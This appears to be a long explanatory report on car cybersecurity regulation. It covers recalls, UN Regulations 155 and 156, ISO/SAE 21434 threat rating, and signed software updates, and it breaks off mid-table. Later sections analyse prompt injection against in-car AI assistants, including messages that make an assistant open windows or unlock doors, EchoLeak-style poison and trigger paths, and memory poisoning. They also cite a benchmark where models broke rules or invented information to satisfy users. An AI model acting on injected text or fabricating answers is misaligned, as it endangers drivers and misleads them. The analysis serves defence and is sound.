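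The recall mattered because regulators have usually identified defects by counting failures. A part that wears out will fail in a few cars first, which gives the maker and the regulator some warning, but a security flaw may cause no failures until someone attacks years later, and then thousands of cars could fail on the same day. NHTSA's request showed that it would act before anyone was harmed. The agency's draft guidance made this a general principle by saying that a defect exists when the cause of a software risk is known, even if nothing has failed.

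The draft also listed factors for judging whether a security flaw poses an unreasonable risk, including how long ago the flaw was discovered, how much expertise and equipment an attacker needs, how much is publicly known about the system, and how long the opportunity to attack lasts. The Jeep was a mixed case on these factors because Chrysler had known about the flaw for 18 months, but the attack took experts a long time to develop. NHTSA added that a low expected frequency may count for less when the possible harm is substantial. In the final version that September, NHTSA (2016) kept the principle about known causes but left the security factors for later guidance, after commenters asked for more review. Makers therefore knew that a hackable car could be defective, but this guidance gave them no settled test for when it was.

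The same law could plausibly cover a hijackable AI assistant in a car, since NHTSA says that software outside the vehicle can sometimes count as equipment. The law would not cover a household robot. A recall also needs a remedy. Chrysler could close the open service, but a maker faced with prompt injection might have to remove the assistant's access to the locks or windows.

NHTSA was in a strong position that month for an unrelated reason. On 2 July it had held a public hearing on Chrysler's handling of 23 earlier recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015), published on 27 July, announced a $105 million civil penalty for failures in handling those recalls. None of the penalty was for the Jeep hack, but the pending case may have made Chrysler less willing to refuse NHTSA's request.

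### How many cars got the repair

Chrysler began notifying owners on 25 August 2015. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives these totals for the original recall:

| Report filed | Vehicles remedied | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

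The final share is very high, though "remedied" includes cars that needed no repair when inspected and cars returned to inventory. The slower start matters more for security, because about a year after the recall began, one car in five still lacked a recorded repair. Without Sprint's block, an attacker would have had all that time to use a method the researchers had described publicly in August 2015.

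NHTSA investigators reviewed 30 complaints and field reports from people who suspected hacking, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed query RQ15-004. Owners or the company had submitted 26 of them after the WIRED article, and most concerned features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three involved stalled engines and one sudden acceleration, but the investigators confirmed no hacking in any of them. A search of complaints can find only attacks that an owner noticed and reported, so it could have missed secret tracking of a car's location. NHTSA concluded that the work by Sprint and Chrysler appeared to have eliminated the flaws that might let someone control the vehicles remotely.

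## UN Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434 and how threats are rated

American recall law applies to flaws in cars that people already own. The European Union, Japan and some other markets have added a check before sale. Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must show how it protects a new model against hacking to get type approval, the official permission it needs to sell that model. The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules are open to countries outside Europe.

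UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess the risk of attacks on each model but lets them choose the method. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021, describes one method. Carmakers who use it give each threat a risk value from 1 to 5, which helps them decide what to fix.

### What a maker has to show

A government authority first audits the company and then examines each type of vehicle it wants to sell. The audit covers the company's "cyber security management system", meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as amended up to January 2025, requires this system to cover development, production and the period afterwards until no vehicle of the type is still running. The company needs processes for finding, rating and treating risks, testing its vehicles, keeping risk assessments current, and detecting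 and responding to attacks. A company that passes gets a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

For each vehicle type, the maker must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment covering the parts, how they interact and the outside systems they connect to. It must protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test that the protections work. The authority checks the documents and then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. If the maker rates a risk too low, the authority may therefore be less likely to test the protections against it.

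Only the vehicle's maker can obtain approval, so it is also responsible for its suppliers' parts. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, tells makers in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* to identify the risks their suppliers introduce and pass security requirements down to those suppliers, for example through contracts. If a supplier treats its design as a trade secret, the authority must still receive enough information, in confidence, to make its checks.

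This partly solves the problem that the Impala researchers found at the boundaries between suppliers' code, but it doesn't give the carmaker the right to read a supplier's source code. *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies still share their threat analyses unevenly. The full design of a vehicle also often stays secret, which makes it hard for a supplier to judge how serious a newly discovered flaw is.

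After sale, the maker must continually monitor vehicles on the road, using their data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. It must also deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define.

Under these rules, Chrysler would probably have had to tell an authority about the Jeep's open service long before it released a patch. It could still have argued that taking 18 months to release the patch was reasonable.

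### The list of threats

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every maker must consider, in seven groups: back-end servers, communication channels, update procedures, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and design weaknesses. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers update procedures in detail. The annex also lists mitigations, which the maker must apply where they are relevant to a risk it has found. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the maker must find another.

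Several entries match what went wrong in the Impala and the Jeep:

| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded internet ports left open | Good development practice, adequate testing | The Jeep's open service |
| Getting around network separation to send CAN messages | Good practice in system design and integration | Impala units that linked two buses |
| Diagnostic devices used for an attack | Security controls on external interfaces | The infected diagnostic tool |
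| Malicious diagnostic messages | Checks that messages are authentic and unaltered | Disabling the Jeep's brakes |
| Malicious messages on the internal network | Detection, which makers "should" consider | False CAN messages in both cars |

The wording is so broad that "good practice" could mean a strict gateway between the radio and the brakes or something much weaker, and the authority has to decide whether a maker's version is enough. Under the annex, makers should consider detecting false messages inside the car, but it does not specifically require control units to verify who sent a message. A car with a plain CAN bus could therefore pass if its maker protected the bus in other ways.

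### How an authority audits a carmaker

Each country's authority sets its own criteria. Italy's transport ministry published its method in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022). A team of two or three people spends up to six days reading the company's documents and up to five days on site, and gives each item on a checklist 2, 1 or 0 points. The company fails if it gets any zeros or averages below 1.4. If it averages between 1.4 and 1.7, it has to make corrections and go through another audit. It passes if it averages at least 1.7. Companies that pass get a follow-up audit at least every twelve months.

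For a vehicle type, the Italian method allows up to three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on the vehicle, normally with help from outside experts. Miller and Valasek worked on the Jeep for months. Two days should be enough to confirm that a documented login check works, but inspectors would need luck to find an open service that the maker had overlooked.

Some authorities might also be stricter than others. The regulation requires them to share their methods and criteria through a UN database, where other authorities can comment. A maker can still get its company certificate in one country and its type approval in another. A proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would require the same authority to issue both. In September, a UN working group was still reviewing proposals on these arrangements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

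### Where the regulation applies

The regulation entered into force in January 2021. The European Union made it mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles produced from July 2024, according to the UNECE announcement carried by Newsfile. Japan planned to apply it immediately, and South Korea chose to start with a national guideline. China has prepared its own mandatory standards, aligned with the UN rules. In 2024, Oberti and colleagues expected these to cover new models from January 2025 and all models from January 2026.

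The regulation covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and trailers that have at least one control unit. It also covers motorcycles and other light vehicles, with a longer transition period. It does not cover household robots or cars that were already on the road when the rules took effect. For a car first approved before July 2024, a maker that could show it had developed the car too early to follow the new processes only had to demonstrate that it had "adequately considered" security.

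The United States has not joined this system. It keeps its own safety standards and does not officially recognise UN type approvals, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* explains. NHTSA updated its cybersecurity best practices in 2022, but they are not binding, so it still compels carmakers mainly through recalls. American buyers may benefit indirectly when a carmaker sells the same model in Europe.

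### Has it made cars safer?

There seems to be no published study of whether Regulation 155 has reduced the number of exploitable flaws in cars. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by a company that sells car security products, warns that passing the audit proves a company had procedures in place on that date, but doesn't prove that its cars will resist attacks that people find afterwards. VicOne's February 2026 report counted 610 car-related security incidents.

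That count is weak evidence about the regulation either way. It could rise because more cars are connected, because more people look for flaws or because makers now have to monitor for attacks. A better test would have independent teams spend equal time trying to break into models designed before and after the rules. Until someone does this, the best argument for the regulation is that it addresses a known cause of delay. GM took nearly five years to repair the Impala partly because nobody at the company was in charge of the problem, and such a company would have trouble passing even a short audit.

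### From a threat to a number

The procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The example below shows how an analyst might apply it to the Jeep, using facts from the published attack. The ratings are illustrative because neither Chrysler nor the researchers published any.

1. Asset. The analyst lists things whose compromise could cause harm, and the property of each that needs protection. Here, the asset is the set of messages that control the engine, transmission, brakes and steering, and the property is their integrity.
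2. Damage scenario. This is a harmful result for road users, described without reference to any method of attack. For example, the Jeep loses power on a busy highway and a truck hits it.
3. Threat scenario. The analyst describes how the asset's protection could fail. In this case, someone outside the car gets the radio to send false messages to the control units.
4. Attack path. This is the sequence of steps that brings the threat about. The attacker reaches the open service over the mobile network, replaces the software on the radio's smaller chip, and sends CAN messages from there. Another path starts from the car's Wi-Fi.
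5. Impact rating. The analyst rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, finance, operation and privacy. A highway collision could kill people, so its safety rating is severe.
6. Feasibility rating. The analyst rates how easy each attack path is, from very low to high. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the easiest.
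7. Risk value. A table combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
8. Treatment. The maker avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it (through insurance, for example) or accepts it. Chrysler could have avoided this risk by disconnecting the radio from the bus that served the brakes, or reduced it by requiring a login.

The worst plausible outcome determines the impact rating here, and the researchers could disable the Jeep's transmission on the highway. The brakes alone might deserve a lower rating because, as *can-train-and-test* (2023) also notes, most of the Jeep's control units ignored brake-disabling messages when the car was moving at speed.

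The standard's example table for step 7, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce, is as follows:

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Rating the Jeep attack

The standard gives three example methods for step 6. The most detailed adds up points for five things the attacker needs, and a higher total means a harder attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines the five as time to find the flaw and carry out the attack, skill and experience, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity (what access the attacker needs, and for how long), and equipment.

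The table below applies this scale to the Jeep for two attackers. The first has to discover everything, as Miller and Valasek did. The second has read their paper and finds the cars still unpatched and reachable.

| Factor | Points on the example scale | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
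| Knowledge | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |
| Feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | Very low | High |
| Risk, with severe impact | | 2 | 5 |

The knowledge score is 0 in both cases because the researchers worked from a car that anyone could buy. The opportunity score is also 0, since the cars were reachable over the mobile network whenever they were connected.

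A maker might well have done nothing about a risk of 2. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, say that in their experience companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. On these scores, a maker with that threshold would have left the Jeep unchanged until the researchers published, when the risk would have risen to the highest possible rating in hundreds of thousands of cars.

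The result also depends heavily on a guess about how long an attack will take, and nobody can estimate that to within a week for an unknown attack. Suppose an analyst expects an expert with specialised equipment to need four weeks. The total is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14, which gives medium feasibility and a risk of 4. If the analyst expects five weeks, the time score jumps from 4 to 17. The total becomes 27, feasibility falls to very low, and the risk drops to 2.

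There is also no factor for the number of cars an attacker can reach. *can-train-and-test* points out that the Jeep attack could have extended to various Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models, but that would not change any score in the table. Sprint's network block ended the danger of a mass attack over the mobile network, leaving only attackers near the car. If an analyst scored that as a difficult opportunity, the follower's total would rise from 7 to 17, giving medium feasibility and a risk of 4, only one point lower than before.

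### Physical access and the second attacker

The standard's other two methods are simpler. One rates attacks only by how close the attacker has to be. Any attack over a network gets a high feasibility rating, so the Jeep would have had a risk of 5 from the start, while any attack that needs physical access gets a very low rating. The other uses part of CVSS, a general scoring system for software flaws, and Breier and Hou calculate that it always gives the same result for physical attacks.

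Toyota and critics of the first Impala paper dismissed attacks that required access to the car, and these two methods rate such attacks lower for the same reason. But an attacker can take apart one unit and use what they learn to attack other cars from a distance. Breier and Hou cite a 2016 case in which researchers read keys from a control unit's software. A group of carmakers had used those keys across many vehicles, so the researchers then needed only one intercepted signal to clone a remote control.

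Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks of this kind on car components. In eight, the attacker either obtained a secret or software common to many units, or defeated a check that the unit's other protections depended on. The two simpler methods would rate all ten as very low in feasibility. Breier and Hou chose the cases by hand and included only successful attacks, so the proportions don't represent car attacks in general. Even so, methods that would give ten successful attacks such a low rating are a poor guide to feasibility.

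They also found that publishing an attack can greatly change its score under the points method. One technique, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a software check, scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a later attacker who owns the car. Its feasibility rating rises from very low to high, though the component hasn't changed. Smart card evaluators deal with this by rating the effort to find an attack separately from the effort to reuse it, which ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't do.

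Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks from the start by how hard they are for someone following a published method, unless there is evidence that the hard work must be repeated on every unit. Cars often stay in service for more than a decade, so it is reasonable to assume that someone will publish a method in that time. The same reasoning applies to the Jeep. Rating attacks this way makes more risks look serious, which is costly for makers, but the design doesn't become dangerous when someone publishes an attack.

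A second recommendation, which would be useful well beyond hardware, is that a component should not be rated as resistant to an attack until someone has produced evidence that it is. For the most serious cases, the evidence should be test results that the maker can review, and a supplier's description of its countermeasures isn't enough.

### Parts whose behaviour nobody can specify

Several researchers doubt that this method suits AI agents. Eslami and Yu (2025) argue in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN rules assume components that are deterministic (the same input always produces the same response) and have well-defined behaviour. They say the rules therefore miss failures in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory or shifts its goals. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* likewise describes TARA as a method for deterministic systems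 with well-defined interfaces.

This argument has some merit. An analyst can list how a brake unit responds to each type of message and trace the consequences, but no such list exists for a language model. The *Agent2Agent* paper cites CAR-bench, a test of car assistants, in which even leading reasoning models of early 2026 could consistently handle fewer than half of the tasks with ambiguous requests. They frequently broke rules or made up information to satisfy the user. If a model is that unpredictable with honest drivers, an analyst can't be confident of having found every path an attacker could take.

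The criticism applies to only some of the steps, because most of them don't assume determinism. An analyst can identify the door locks as an asset, and a burglary as the damage, without knowing how the model works. The analyst can also make an unpredictable component simple to analyze by assuming the worst, that injected text might trigger any tool call the agent can make.

Car security specialists have also dealt with attacks that work only some of the time. In one attack on an instrument cluster that Breier and Hou describe, researchers disrupted the chip's power supply about 300,000 times over three days before they had a complete copy of its software. Such attacks are easy to rate, because the scale counts all those attempts as three days of the attacker's time.

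The regulation is also flexible, because carmakers must consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the examples in Annex 5 and find a better measure if the listed one isn't sufficient. None of those examples concerns a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text. The nearest is "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", for which the listed mitigation is to check that messages are authentic and unaltered. As with signed emails, this check doesn't stop a model from following an instruction in a genuine message. A carmaker that leaves prompt injection out of its assessment in 2026 would still have a hard time defending the omission.

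The model can also change after approval, which is a harder problem. A maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's security performance, and the authority may then ask for further tests. A new version of an assistant's model could well count as such a modification, since it may respond differently to the same hostile text. If the model runs on another company's servers, the carmaker may not know when it changed. Its contract with that company would have to guarantee notice of changes and leave time for new tests.

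Eslami and Yu propose keeping the unpredictable parts away from the controls. In their design, one agent talks to the user and another suggests driving manoeuvres, but neither commands an actuator. A separate component, with fixed rules and no memory, checks each suggestion against limits on acceleration, distance and road geometry. A conventional TARA suits this checker much better than it suits a model. The checker would catch a dangerous swerve but might allow a smooth drive to the wrong address.

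### Separating the harm from the route

The *Agent2Agent* paper keeps the basic structure of the car method but rebuilds two parts of it for agents. Its framework, AgentHeLLM, separates what an attacker harms from how the attacker reaches it, as TARA does with damage scenarios and attack paths.

Popular lists of AI threats often mix methods of attack with consequences. Of ten categories in a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, the paper classifies seven as methods, two as consequences and one as both. In "memory poisoning", for example, an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory, which might be done to track the driver, frighten them or bias the agent's recommendations. An engineer who ticks off "memory poisoning" may have considered only one of these consequences, and may also have missed other ways of causing the same harm.

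AgentHeLLM starts with the victims, who can be the people in the car, people the agent can contact in the driver's name, other road users, or the companies that provide the system. For the people in the car, the paper draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to define seven kinds of asset: life and health, mental well-being, privacy, knowledge and belief, money and property, reputation, and relationships. Its damage scenarios include an assistant that pesters the driver with questions on a highway, one that drains an electric car's battery by running the heating at full power, and one that reveals a medical appointment to colleagues in the car.

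This list is broader than the standard's four impact categories and includes some things that an engineer focused on brakes would probably overlook. Carmakers may not need all of it, though. It covers both biased restaurant recommendations and collisions, and a team with limited time still has to put collisions first.

For the route, the framework draws the system as a graph. Some points are actors, such as the driver, the car's agent or an outside agent. Others are stores of data, such as a calendar, an inbox or the agent's memory. Actors can read from a store, write to it, start a conversation with another actor or reply in one. An attack usually needs two paths through this graph:

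- A poison path carries the attacker's text to a place where the agent could read it.
- A trigger path causes the agent to read it.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had this form. The attacker's email did nothing in the victim's inbox until the user asked an ordinary question that led the assistant to retrieve it. Sometimes the attacker also has to arrange the trigger, which is a smaller attack within the main one. The paper includes a program that searches a diagram of the system for such combinations and ranks them by the number of actions needed.

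The distinction helps with defence because a maker can block either path. It can stop strangers from adding entries to a calendar, or stop the agent from reading strangers' entries while it has access to the door locks. A plain list of threats wouldn't show that these two measures address the same attack.

However, the framework doesn't solve the rating problem. It shows whether a path exists but doesn't estimate how likely the attack is to succeed, and it treats every connection as equally easy to exploit. It also assumes that the set of agents stays fixed, and it has not yet been tested on production systems.

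### Why prompt injection strains the feasibility scale

Suppose a stranger sends a driver a message that makes the car's assistant open the windows. The attacker needs less than a day and an ordinary phone, doesn't need special training or secret information about the car, and can send the message at any time. On the example scale for cars, the scores for these five factors add up to 0.

Suppose the supplier improves the model until only an expert who spends a month on the wording can hijack it. That adds 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 10, so feasibility is still rated high. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini that adapts ISO 21434 to AI assistants, treats a victim's email address as restricted information. If that adds another 3 points, the total is 13, the top of the high band. The scale therefore gives the same rating to a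 model that obeys nearly every stranger and one that almost never obeys them.

The points were meant for attacks in which discovery and equipment are the main obstacles. With prompt injection, the obstacle is often the model's tendency to ignore the text, and that is a matter of probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

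1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In one test, Ye and colleagues found that plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on most of the models. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who made 35 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who doesn't care which car responds could send one message to each of 10,000 drivers and expect to hijack about 200 assistants. A low success rate therefore protects an individual driver from a single message much better than it protects a fleet.

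Converting this rate into time, as with the 300,000 attempts on the instrument cluster, would leave the time score at 0, because sending 35 messages takes only minutes. The rate isn't stable either. Attempts with similar wording may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do far better than the formula predicts. A new version of the model can also change the rate suddenly.

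*Invitation Is All You Need!* adds a useful factor that the car scale lacks, which is how much the victim has to do. An attack that needs no user action is rated most dangerous, followed by one that waits for a common request, such as asking about the day's meetings, and then one that needs a rarer request. This factor corresponds roughly to the length of AgentHeLLM's trigger path.

Makers could also measure the success rate and include it in the rating. Skilled testers would need many attempts to revise their attacks, because a fixed set of injections measures resistance only to attackers who don't keep trying. Breier and Hou's rule about evidence would fit well here. A supplier's claim to have trained its model to resist injection would get no credit until such a test supported it, and would lose that credit when the supplier changed the model.

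For now, a maker using the car scale should probably accept that the feasibility of injection will be rated high and concentrate on impact. At that rating, the risk is 5 if the agent can cause severe harm, 3 if the harm is moderate, and 1 if it is negligible. An assistant that can only change the radio station would rate near the bottom even if its model were easy to fool. If it can also unlock the doors while the owner is away, the rating should reflect the harm of a burglary, and training the model better would not lower it.

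## Software updates as repair route and as way in

To fix a flaw in cars it has already sold, a maker usually needs a way to replace the software inside them, which is also what an attacker wants. Miller and Valasek reached the Jeep's brakes by putting altered software on a chip that did not check for Chrysler's signature. An update channel that accepts code from the wrong person is worse than most of the flaws it could repair, because it may reach every car in the fleet.

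### Three repairs

Chrysler relied on the Jeep's owners to load the repair from a USB stick it mailed them, or to visit a dealer. FCA's *Safety Recall R40* (2015) lists the precautions: the car needed at least a quarter of a tank, nobody was to leave it unattended during the update, and the stick could permanently damage the radio of any other FCA vehicle.

An update on a USB stick needs no network connection, and an attacker would have to mail many sticks to copy the method on a large scale. But it is slow, as the Jeep recall showed, and it teaches owners to plug in anything that arrives in the mail with a carmaker's logo on it. The Impala researchers had already taken over a car with a disc that carried a false update.

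General Motors' late repair of the Impala's OnStar unit required no action from owners. According to the WIRED report that emptywheel (2015) quotes, GM sent it silently over the same cellular connection the researchers had used to break in. The antivirus company Bitdefender speculated that GM might have exploited the flaws itself to get in. Even if it did not, the repair would have looked much like an attack from inside the unit, since in both cases someone connects from outside and changes the code it runs.

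Tesla built its cars to receive software updates over the air. In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, told Tesla that its researchers could remotely control functions of a Model S, including the brakes. Electrek's *Tesla releases more details on the Chinese hack and the subsequent fix* describes flaws in the car's web browser and operating system. Unlike the Jeep, the Tesla had a gateway between the touchscreen computer and the CAN bus, but the researchers replaced the gateway's software with their own.

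Tesla patched both flaws and added code signing, so the car would install only software signed with a key Tesla held. It reportedly did this within ten days of the report. Tesla's technology chief, JB Straubel, said that without such checks "the door is thrown wide open anytime anyone finds a new vulnerability". Owners did not have to visit a dealer (Fortune, 2016).

The ten days somewhat understate how long the fix took, because Tesla had already been working on code signing for months. Other carmakers had resisted code signing. Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, suggested in Help Net Security's *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars' security* that one reason was that they had less control than Tesla over their suppliers, dealers, and independent mechanics and tools. A car that accepts only software signed by its maker also prevents independent mechanics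 from changing its software for legitimate reasons.

Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the group bypassed Tesla's code signing the next year and again controlled several of the car's control units remotely. Tesla sent out patches in July 2017 and said most active cars received them. A signature check is software and can have flaws, so being able to replace a broken one within weeks probably protected Tesla's customers as much as the check did.

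### What a machine should check before installing

To sign an update, the maker uses a secret key to compute a code from the update's contents. The car holds a matching public key, which can check such a code but can't produce one. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed this update and nobody has changed it since. That leaves several ways to cause harm with genuine software, so a careful design adds other checks:

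1. The car verifies the signature and discards anything that fails.
2. It compares version numbers and refuses an update older than what it already has. Last year's software still carries a valid signature, along with the flaw that this year's version repaired. This is rollback protection.
3. It checks that its information is recent. An attacker who controls the connection could keep replaying an old message that nothing new is available. The Update Framework, a general design for secure updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack. If each message has an expiry date, the car can notice that something is wrong.
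4. It confirms that the update is meant for this car and fits the software on its other control units.
5. It makes sure it has enough power to finish, and keeps the old version until the new one has started properly.
6. If the new version fails, it goes back to the old one.

The second and sixth steps conflict, because recovery means installing an older version. A car can avoid the conflict by allowing the previous version until it has confirmed that the new software runs, and only then raising its minimum permitted version. An attacker can also raise the recorded version number so high that every later genuine update looks out of date, which The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack.

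All these checks depend on the secret key. If the key is on an internet-connected server, the server can prepare a different set of updates for each car on request, but anyone who breaks in can sign anything. A key kept in a safe is much harder to steal, but makers can't use it to answer thousands of cars an hour. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) presents earlier systems as forcing makers to choose between the two.

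Uptane, an update design for cars that builds on The Update Framework, uses both offline and online keys. An image repository holds descriptions of every available update for every control unit, signed with keys that the maker keeps offline. A director repository uses online keys to sign descriptions of the updates that a particular car should install. The car installs an update only if the two repositories' descriptions of it match.

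An attacker who breaks into the director can withhold repairs or choose a bad combination of genuine updates, but can't add new code, because the image repository hasn't signed it. The chip maker Renesas points out that a manufacturer can also require a minimum number of signatures. If two of three keyholders must sign, one stolen key is not enough.

Within each repository, the Uptane standard divides the signing among four roles. The root role defines which keys are valid for the other roles and can replace a stolen key. The targets role describes the update files, the snapshot role defines which descriptions belong together, and the timestamp role shows that this set is current. The timestamp key is the most exposed because computers have to sign with it constantly, but a thief who has only that key can't approve any software.

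Staged release protects against a maker's own mistakes. A maker with a million cars might send an update to 10,000 of them, watch for failures for a few days, and then continue. For security repairs the delay creates a risk, since an attacker can compare the new software with the old, work out what the flaw was, and use it against the 990,000 cars still waiting. Staging also does little to stop an intruder who controls the server that manages the release, because the intruder would send a malicious update to every car at once. A delay is more dependable when someone other than the maker can impose it.

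### When the maker is the worry

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, set out to impose such a delay after testing two electric buses in 2025. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes testing a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. A Newsday photo caption dates a test of the Yutong's communications to 14 August.

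The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, but Yutong could reach each bus directly for updates and diagnostics. This access, through a Romanian SIM card, included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop a bus or put it out of action. Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown that Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's version is more careful, since it describes access that would make a shutdown possible but no actual shutdown.

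Yutong denied that it could control the buses. *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, published by Sustainable Bus, reports the company's statement that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with the access to the power system that Ruter found. One possible explanation is that Yutong was describing how it uses the connection, while Ruter was describing what the connection allows. If so, Ruter's description matters more for security, because a company can change its practice, a government can force it to, or an intruder can use the connection differently.

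None of the signature checks would protect Ruter from a Yutong update that stopped every bus, because Yutong has the keys to sign it. The problem isn't limited to Chinese makers, since Tesla and GM have the same kind of power over their customers' cars, but a buyer may trust some makers and governments more than others.

Ruter said it was developing firewalls for local control and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus. It would also set stricter security requirements for future purchases. The bus's critical functions have only one connection to the outside world, so the bus is easy to cut off. Ruter warned that the next generation of buses would be more integrated and harder to secure this way.

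An operator may not learn much from examining an update, because finished software is difficult to read even for specialists and a few harmful lines are easy to miss. Delaying the update may be more useful, since it gives Ruter time to hear whether the same update has caused trouble in another city, but it also delays urgent repairs. The VDL bus can't receive updates over the air, so it avoids this problem, and Ruter called it "not that interesting" for that reason. Its operator would have to repair a serious flaw bus by bus, much as Chrysler did with its vehicles.

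Ruter also reported that experts had found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. So an operator may be trusting both the maker and a company it has never dealt with.

### What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require

UN Regulation 156 applies to vehicles that can receive software updates. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it covers tractors as well as cars, trucks and trailers. In the European Union, it has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers use updates to change approved features after registration, and since July 2024 to new types in general.

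Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), as under Regulation 155, the authority audits the company and then examines each vehicle type. The maker must record the purpose of every update, which functions it may affect, whether any of them are type-approved, and whether the maker sought approval for the change. It must also confirm that the update passed its tests and will be carried out safely and securely.

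According to a summary by the Italian engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the vehicle itself must protect the delivery mechanism, check that updates are genuine and unaltered, and have enough power to complete them. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, adds that the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version if an update fails. Before an update, drivers must be able to find out what it changes, how long it takes and which functions they will lose meanwhile. Afterwards, they must be able to find out whether it worked. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update finishes.

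The regulation also provides for an identification number for the software used in approved functions. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with what the authority approved, so the maker has to protect it against tampering. This would have helped in the GM case, where owners had no way to tell whether the silent repair had reached their cars.

ISO 24089, an engineering standard from 2023, covers the same work in more practical terms, including company processes and how update packages are assembled and distributed. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest standard to Regulation 156. A 2026 proposal to revise the regulation's official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to ISO 24089 for support, but the guidance is not mandatory. Neither the regulation nor the standard prescribes Uptane, so a maker can comply with a simpler arrangement of keys if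 it convinces the authority that this is secure.

### When support ends

Under Regulation 155, a maker should watch for attacks until no vehicle of the type is still running. It is unclear who could enforce this years later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the responsible UN working group in May 2026 what legal basis such duties have once production ends, and what happens to safety if the maker stops operating and can't fulfil them. Regulation 156 requires the approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production ends, but having the documents is not enough to repair a car.

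If code signing restricts a machine to software from its maker, nobody else can fix it once the maker is gone. The owner is left with a connected machine whose known flaws are permanent. The signing keys may also outlast the company, and a buyer who acquires them in a bankruptcy sale, together with the servers, can install code on every machine still connected.

A maker can prepare for this while it still has staff. It could deposit its keys and source code with a third party that would take over repairs, or send a final update that lets the machine work without any outside connection. The second option suits a car or a vacuum cleaner better than a robot whose planner runs on the maker's servers, because that robot may not work at all without them.

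### What changes an AI agent

A car's behaviour changes mostly when someone replaces its software. An agent's behaviour can change even if its program files stay the same, because it also depends on the model's weights, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), plug-ins, memory, and tool servers (programs on other computers that offer the agent tools over a network).

| Part | Who can change it | Can someone sign and version it? |
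|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in the machine | The maker or model supplier | Yes, like any other file |
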